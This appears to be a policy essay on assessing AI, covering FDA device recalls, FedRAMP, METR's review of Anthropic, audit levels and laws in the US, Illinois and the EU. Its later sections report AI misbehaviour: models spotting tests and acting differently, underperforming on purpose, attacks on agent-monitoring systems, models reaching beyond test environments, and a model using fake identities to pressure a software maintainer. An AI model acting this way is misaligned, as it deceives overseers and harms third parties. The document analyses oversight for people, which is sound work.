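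Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too soon. Wider use would explain the result at least as well. Public companies tend to be larger, and a program running in 2,000 hospitals has many more chances to fail where someone will notice than one running in 20. Large companies may also collect complaints better and be more willing to announce a recall. Public companies' devices accounted for nearly 99 percent of the recalled units, which fits this explanation, but Lee and colleagues could not compare recalls with the number of units in use.

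The link with missing validation is more plausible because most of the recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which a clinical test might reveal. But 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, so some recalls probably had nothing to do with the AI. A company may also have tested its device without describing the test in the public summary.

A later study found much weaker evidence of such a link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which 43 had recalls by August 2024. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The plausible values ranged from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference, or even slightly fewer recalls among devices with missing information. The abstract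 nevertheless describes the link as a finding. The statistical method pulls uncertain estimates toward no effect, which may be one reason the figure is lower than Lee's. The two samples must also overlap heavily, so the studies are not independent tests. Missing evidence probably predicts some additional recalls, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

### The FDA's decisions in 2026

In October 2025, a consultancy acting for the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. A manufacturer that already had one clearance for a type of program could then have sold later programs of that type without a new review. This would have moved the FDA toward judging the manufacturer instead of the product, as the Federal Aviation Administration does when it relies on Boeing's engineers. The Radiological Society of North America objected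 that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones, and that few medical AI programs had gone through trials on new patients.

On April 1, 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) requirements. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. It also wrote that a 510(k) clearance, which the FDA itself issues, may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes behind even the cleared device, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency instead pointed companies to predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes its intended updates in advance and the FDA reviews them along with the original product.

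The legal test of substantial equivalence has not changed. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (RAPS) describes the paper's approach as "competency-based," but the paper is a consultation and is not binding. The FDA's guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025. The agency now plans to finish it in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

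### Security documents and incomplete submissions

In December 2022, Congress made the security part of the review less dependent on resemblance by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to submissions made since March 29, 2023, for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the device goes on sale, and a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other ready-made components in the device's software. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates, as soon as possible for critical flaws.

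This list is useful even if the review misses something. When researchers discover a flaw in a widely used component, the manufacturer can look up which of its devices contain that component, much as Roche used certification records to work out which Infineon chips were probably affected. A company also cannot excuse its device's poor security by citing an equally insecure predicate, since the new device has to meet the requirements itself.

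The FDA can enforce these rules before the main review begins, because it screens each 510(k) submission for completeness within 15 days. If required material is missing, the agency puts the submission on hold, and the company must complete it within 180 days or start again. To give companies time to adapt, the FDA said it would generally not turn away submissions over the new security documents alone before October 1, 2023.

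Under a similar rule, FedRAMP could have returned Microsoft's package in the spring of 2020 because it lacked data flow diagrams, instead of spending years asking for them. FedRAMP would first have had to define what an acceptable diagram contained, which would also have addressed Bergin's complaint. But screening only checks that a document is present, so Microsoft's incomplete white paper on encryption might have passed.

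The FDA can also refuse more easily than FedRAMP could, because a company may not sell a new device that needs clearance until the FDA clears it.

### Clearances that expire

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require tests on new patients before clearing AI devices or grant clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Under the second option, hospitals could start using a promising stroke program now, and its maker would have, say, two years to show that it works there.

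Under the 1976 law, old devices stayed on sale until the FDA acted, so they benefited from twenty years of delay. An expiry date would make a clearance lapse unless the FDA acted, giving the company a reason to collect the data. The FDA would not have to find the staff or the resolve to revoke anything.

But hospitals would have adopted the program by the time its clearance expired. The FDA would then face the same choice FedRAMP faced with GCC High, and it could grant an extension as easily as FedRAMP granted an authorization. An expiry date is most credible when users can switch to another product, as a hospital often can with a program that reads scans. Letting an implant's clearance lapse could stop new sales but wouldn't help people who already have the implant.

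Another objection is that many companies would pay for studies that confirmed their devices were fine, since about 94 percent of the devices in Lee's sample had no recall. Small companies would find the cost hardest to bear, although their devices may also have the least evidence from use. The FDA could limit the rule to devices whose errors are both dangerous and hard for a doctor to notice.

### Applying this to cloud services and AI models

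FedRAMP reviewers compare each cloud service with written requirements rather than with services already approved, so a weak service approved in 2015 does not lower the standard for a rival in 2025. Drift is more of a danger after approval, because providers change their services constantly. A certifier that compares each change only with the previous version could approve many small changes without noticing their combined effect.

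The same could happen with AI models, whose developers release new versions every few months. An assessor could save a lot of work by testing only what seems to have changed since the last version. The mesh study suggests comparing each version with a fixed, well-tested baseline as well as with its immediate predecessor, and keeping the evidence on that baseline available to others.

The 510(k) comparison begins with a device's intended use, but a general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. Two models with nearly the same design can also differ greatly in what they can do. Resemblance is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for a surgical mesh, whose material and strength a laboratory can measure.

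Medicine also has far better records of what happens after approval. The FDA's recall and adverse event databases are incomplete, but outside researchers can use them to link failures to clearances and predicates, and publish results that embarrass the agency. Cloud services and AI models have no comparable public register, so nobody could repeat the study of recalled predicates with FedRAMP's authorizations, or check whether the services with the largest gaps in their packages later had the most breaches.

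## What outside assessors of AI models can and cannot examine

Without a public register of failures, people outside an AI company learn about its models mainly from what the company publishes and from the assessors it lets in. As with GCC High, what those assessors can vouch for depends on what the company shows them. But an AI model would still be hard to judge in several ways even if the company showed them everything.

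An assessor may test how a model behaves by giving it questions and tasks. The assessor may also try to get past the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon. Other assessments may examine how managers decide that a model is ready for release, or the developer's security, since a thief who copied the model could run it without those filters.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessor who tests only a model can draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a developer may use a new model for its own research before selling it, and a test of the model already on sale would miss any harm the new one does inside the company. They therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its software.

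### What each kind of access can support

Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help an amateur break into a bank's computers. An assessor who has only the public interface, meaning the website or connection that customers use, can disprove the claim by getting such help once, but proving it is much harder. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, an assessor who makes 1,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of seeing them all fail. If criminals later make a million attempts, about 100 will succeed.

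An assessor using the public interface also cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it before it reached the model. Testing the model without the filter can show what it would do for someone who got around the filter.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test models they used internally. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's announcement, METR could also read the models' chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning can help an assessor tell whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

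An assessor with access to a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can test the model harder by training it further on examples of hacking and seeing how much ability that brings out. Training records show how the developer built the model and how quickly its models are improving.

Interviews help the assessor make sense of the records. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers interviews the most important kind of access. Chiodo said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

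| Access | A claim it can support | What the assessor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Someone can defeat this safeguard | Customers will keep getting the same version |
| Model without its filters | The model can do this task | The developer will release this model and not a different one |
| Weights | Further training did not bring out this ability | Nobody else knows a better way to bring it out |
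| Training and test records | The developer's models are improving at about this rate | The records are accurate and complete |
| Interviews and records of decisions | Managers knew about this result before the release | Staff are candid, and the assessor has met the right ones |

Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. Developers have some good reasons to share less than assessors want, because every outsider who holds secret information is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

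### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an assessment need to know how much of it relies on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. Readers can use the level to see what they must assume to trust the auditor's conclusions.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Auditors take less for granted at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

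In the example of the bank's computers, an AAL-1 auditor might report that the safeguards held up in testing, but would be assuming that the developer supplied the version it sells and described its filters accurately. An AAL-2 auditor might check that description by reading the filters' records and questioning the engineers who run the filters. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that nobody had altered the records or prepared a special version for the test.

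Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most capable. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet. Some of them work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate what auditors can already do.

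A level describes confidence in the audit rather than the safety of the model, so a dangerous model could go through an AAL-4 audit and get a damning report. Buyers could easily miss this, as some apparently did with the Orange Book's C2 rating. A high level would not rule out honest mistakes either, as the flaw in Infineon's chips showed.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much an assessor can learn without running a model. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less time to keep the models safe.

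For about eleven weeks from August 12, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of this data, which included measurements from training, unreleased models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests) and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

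According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR alone decided its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

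The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

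The published figures are therefore better evidence of some acceleration than of a doubling. The data on unreleased models helped because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone who knew only about the released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept its old pace. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Staff opinion would have been a poor substitute for the records. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may not speed up as much, because a researcher may write the code for an experiment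 in an hour and then wait days for the result.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal," as Brinsa reports.

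Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing such information could add to the danger that METR was studying. But the information is also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell how much each concern influenced the redactions.

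Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko she still expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR's assessment had some features of AAL-2, since METR saw internal records and questioned staff, but it depended on data that Anthropic chose to provide.

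METR had one advantage over FedRAMP's assessors, who reportedly raised their doubts through a back channel. METR could tell every reader that its conclusions depended on evidence they would not see, so skeptical readers can discount those conclusions.

According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. But METR needs access to companies, and it noted that criticizing redactions could affect that access in the future. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that the need for good relations had influenced its judgment. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to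 its main assessment. In the earlier inequality, *B* was a paid assessor's profit from a client's future business, and future access can have the same effect.

### Anthropic's August risk report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models, and it could read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

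The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 15 models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' assessment alongside the policy, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

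Readers could not have learned from the public report alone how close the private estimate was to two. This is good evidence that access to unpublished material can improve public knowledge even when the assessor cannot publish most of it.

An assessor can also criticize a developer's evidence without disputing the developer's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that METR considered a survey on the use of Anthropic's models to be weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. This criticism resembles an auditor's disclaimer of opinion more than a finding that the models were dangerous. The February report also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had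 seen some of this evidence through other work but had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate.

In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. Anthropic had given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for an earlier review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An assessor who has both versions can tell readers whether the redacted parts would change the conclusion.

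### Problems that outside testers have found

Testing can be useful long before anyone can vouch for a whole model. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Outside testers have also found faults in the systems that companies use to monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In a project published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI and reported new vulnerabilities in October.

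No one has to understand the whole model to make findings like these. The tester shows that an attack works, the developer makes a repair, and the tester tries the attack again. But the repair is not confirmed until someone does that last step. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but that METR had not verified this.

A test can also show how a model pursues a goal. Bot Mutiny reported that during a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

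Results that show no dangerous capability can also be informative. If a model cannot do much easier versions of a dangerous task, and is not failing deliberately, an assessor has good reason to think it cannot do the hard one. This argument becomes weaker as models improve. Some benchmarks also stop being useful because models get nearly everything right, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly near that point.

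### Why a developer cannot supply the missing diagram

More access would have closed much of the gap in FedRAMP's review. Engineers wrote the programs that move email through GCC High, and with enough time an engineer could in principle trace where each one encrypts and decrypts a message. An AI developer cannot trace a model's behavior this way. Its engineers write the training program, but training sets the model's billions of weights, and nobody can identify which of them will make the model refuse a future request.

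An assessor with every document and every weight still could not fully explain the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Closing it would be a considerable improvement but would leave both with the same unanswered questions. METR, for example, reported that much of the redacted evidence in its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about them.

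A trial on new patients can show how well a program detects strokes even if nobody knows how it recognizes them, and the FDA could require such a trial where none exists. Assessors can test particular uses of a general-purpose model in the same way, but no trial can cover everything that people will ask the model to do.

### When a model recognizes a test

Assessors who rely on test results also assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Unlike a surgical mesh, a model may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and respond differently.

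Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1 percent of ordinary conversations, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and always refuses when it does. An assessor who runs 1,000 tests should expect to see one failure instead of ten, and has a 37 percent chance of seeing none. If the model recognized every test, the assessor would see no failures, however many tests they ran.

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reported that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer supposed employees of AI labs more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person, but newer ones did not, which makes the effect harder to spot.

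According to an automated summary on the site PulseAugur, METR raised the concern in its March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken assessments of its behavior. METR had this concern even though it had an unredacted copy of the report.

More access can help to a degree. An assessor who can read a developer's records of real use can compare them with the test results, and Chiodo recommends observing a model when it does not detect that it is being watched. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations does not help anticipate new problems. He also said of models recognizing tests, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

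### When the product changes after the assessment

Even a correct assessment may soon be out of date, because developers adjust their models and the software around them, and users find new things to do with them. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. METR published its judgment of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later.

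Cloud services change constantly too, but a provider can often say which parts of a system an update affects. Further training can change a model's behavior in areas the developer did not mean to alter, so an assessor has less reason to assume that old results for those areas still apply.

Continuing access would shorten the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices. They could learn of a new model while Anthropic is still developing it. However, working beside the people they assess may make it harder to criticize them. Chiodo told Krywko in September that auditors who go to Friday drinks with a company's staff come to see them almost as friends, and Edwards called such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

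## Who requires AI model assessments, and on what terms

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get a certificate before releasing an AI model, so they have no equivalent of FedRAMP's "Authorized" label. Oversight instead rests on voluntary promises, state laws that require audits, and government powers to intervene.

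### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

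The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that models had reached beyond their test environments. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding," while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The officials who oversee it, known as the Super Intelligence Force, have no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

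In early December, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

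A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could help write them, but would then be checking its own work. Still, the accord is moving much faster than legislation. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have hired auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois allowed almost 18 months between its governor signing the law and the first required audits.

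Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree to a narrow scope and receive a favorable report, which customers could then take for a general endorsement.

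Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from rules that require qualified assessors. Her description of the gap is still plausible, since the British payment terminals showed that a vendor can advertise an evaluation outsiders know almost nothing about. Her remedies are less certain to work. She suggests accreditation where appropriate, but FedRAMP already recognized both Coalfire and Kratos when they assessed GCC High.

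### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill, SB 315, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records, and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028.

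The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, though the act does not define "financial interest." These rules prohibit a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer that dislikes a critical report can still hire another auditor the following year. The earlier inequality includes this risk as *q*, the extra chance of losing the client.

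The act is stronger on access. Auditors have a right to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer can make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These restrictions would slow an audit but help protect the developer's secrets.

The auditor's task is fairly narrow. A large developer must write a safety framework that sets out how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and the act's related duties. Suppose a framework promises to hold back any model that helps an amateur break into a bank's computers in more than 20 of 100 tests. A model that does so in 15 tests is within the limit, and the auditor can truthfully report compliance, even if most security experts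 would find 15 alarming. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, but the act does not require an opinion on whether any model is safe.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions." It must explain the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect. The state attorney general, who enforces the act, also gets the redacted copy. The developer must keep an unredacted copy, but the audit section gives the attorney general no right to demand it. The act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests.

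Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. Even the smallest company subject to the audits takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it might worry more about bad publicity than about a first fine.

Other states have started with the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 bars anyone not on a new register from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 required a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The coalition, a campaign group that advised lawmakers on several of these bills, argues that auditors have reputations to protect. It cites the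 accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books, though the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them.

A register or license would answer part of Desai's complaint by keeping out unqualified firms, but a developer could still choose the most lenient firm that qualifies.

### What governments can test for themselves

The EU's AI Act lets a public body do the testing. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained from the developer are insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk," the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

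In the EU, missing evidence is a reason to start an evaluation, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. FedRAMP had no comparable power to inspect systems for itself, and it spent years asking for diagrams it never received.

But a developer can sell its model in the meantime. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern," and can restrict or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The developer must supply evidence, but if the evaluators cannot tell whether the model is dangerous, it stays on the market unless the Commission can justify acting.

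The US government tests models before release, but only with the developer's consent. CGTN (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government evaluate their new models, under arrangements begun during Biden's presidency and renegotiated by the Trump administration. The trade publication PPC Land reported that Trump signed an executive order on June 2 setting up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. According to a blog post by Goryachev, the framework was ready by early August and allows testing up to 30 days before release. The post lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants.

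Thirty days is short compared with the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic, although testing one model for particular dangers is a smaller job than studying a company's rate of progress. It is also hard to say what the tests establish, because the White House does not plan to publish the framework or its criteria. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* objects that only a handful of large companies will know the rules. There is a case for keeping individual tests secret, since a developer could train its model to pass published tests and an attacker could learn from them what the government fears. The case is weaker for keeping secret the general standard, or what happens when a model falls short of it.

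### The four arrangements compared

In this table, "silent" means the law has no rule on the point. "None reported" means news accounts of the arrangement mention none.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor? | The developer | The developer | The Commission, which may appoint experts | The government does the testing |
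| Who pays? | The developer, since it does the hiring | The developer, whatever the result | Silent in Article 92; presumably the Commission | None reported; presumably the government |
| What access is guaranteed? | None reported | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The model, including source code | The model for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees |
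| Is "could not assess" a possible result? | None reported | Silent, but the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards | Silent, but insufficient documents can lead to an evaluation | Criteria unpublished |
| What follows from a bad result? | The company fixes the problem and its board committee checks | Publication, and fines for violations | Required changes, restriction or recall, and fines | None reported |
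| What is published? | None reported | A summary and redacted report | Silent on evaluation results | Neither the framework nor its criteria |
| Can people use the model meanwhile? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the Commission acts | Not during a test before release, but the developer can decline the test |

An Illinois auditor who cannot reach a conclusion might issue the equivalent of a disclaimer of opinion, because financial auditing standards allow one. The act also requires the report to describe the information the auditor reviewed, so an attentive reader might notice what was missing. A developer that withheld information the auditor needed would violate the act. But if the evidence did not exist, as often happens with AI models, the auditor's uncertainty has no consequences under the act.

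Congress is considering another arrangement, the FRONTIER Act. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) says the bill would license "Independent Verification Organizations" to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Judging this is harder than checking whether a company followed its framework. The article praises the bill for creating a market in verification. Competition could make assessors cheaper and more skilled, but if developers choose among them, it could also reward the lenient ones. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

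The industry may also write its own standards. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House may permit something similar. Elon Musk wants rival companies to test one another's models. Unlike paid assessors, rivals would have good reason to find faults, but they would also have reason to exaggerate them, and few developers would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

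### Who pays assessors now, and who trusts them

Anthropic is hiring assessors without waiting for a law to require it. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards from inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them.

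*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Under pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund, like the one that paid the plants' auditors in the Gujarat experiment. Anthropic's candor is to its credit, but it does not change Accenture's incentives. Very few companies develop frontier models, so an assessor that has invested $1 billion in evaluating them cannot easily replace a lost client. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and those businesses will be more willing to adopt it if they believe the models are safe. But Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, and a scandal over a lenient report could cost it far more than Anthropic's fees.

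Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on biological threats, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Using several assessors should help, as long as Anthropic does not choose which of them examines the most awkward questions.

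A week after Anthropic described this approach, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether it would create meaningful oversight. The terms give some reason for doubt, because Anthropic selects the evaluators and, EconoTimes reports, can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But METR publicly criticized the company's August risk report, which shows that an invited assessor can do so. It doesn't show that every assessor would, or that METR could if Anthropic withdrew its invitation.

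Some White House officials and AI executives also doubt the assessors' neutrality because they consider existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR, which took part in that investigation. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

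Critics also point to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about catastrophes caused by AI. Friendship with a company's staff might make an assessor too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous might make the same assessor too severe. Neither tie shows that a particular report is wrong. People in the field reply that it has always been small and that former employees are well suited to judge the models. Boeing's engineers also knew the product well and had ties to its maker.

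Replacing these groups with ordinary contractors might not help. The defense contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and it depends on those clients for revenue. Expertise is also scarce. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the field's independence and the state of its science. Even a neutral assessor would give poor assurance if its tests were poor.

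### FedRAMP certificates for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity

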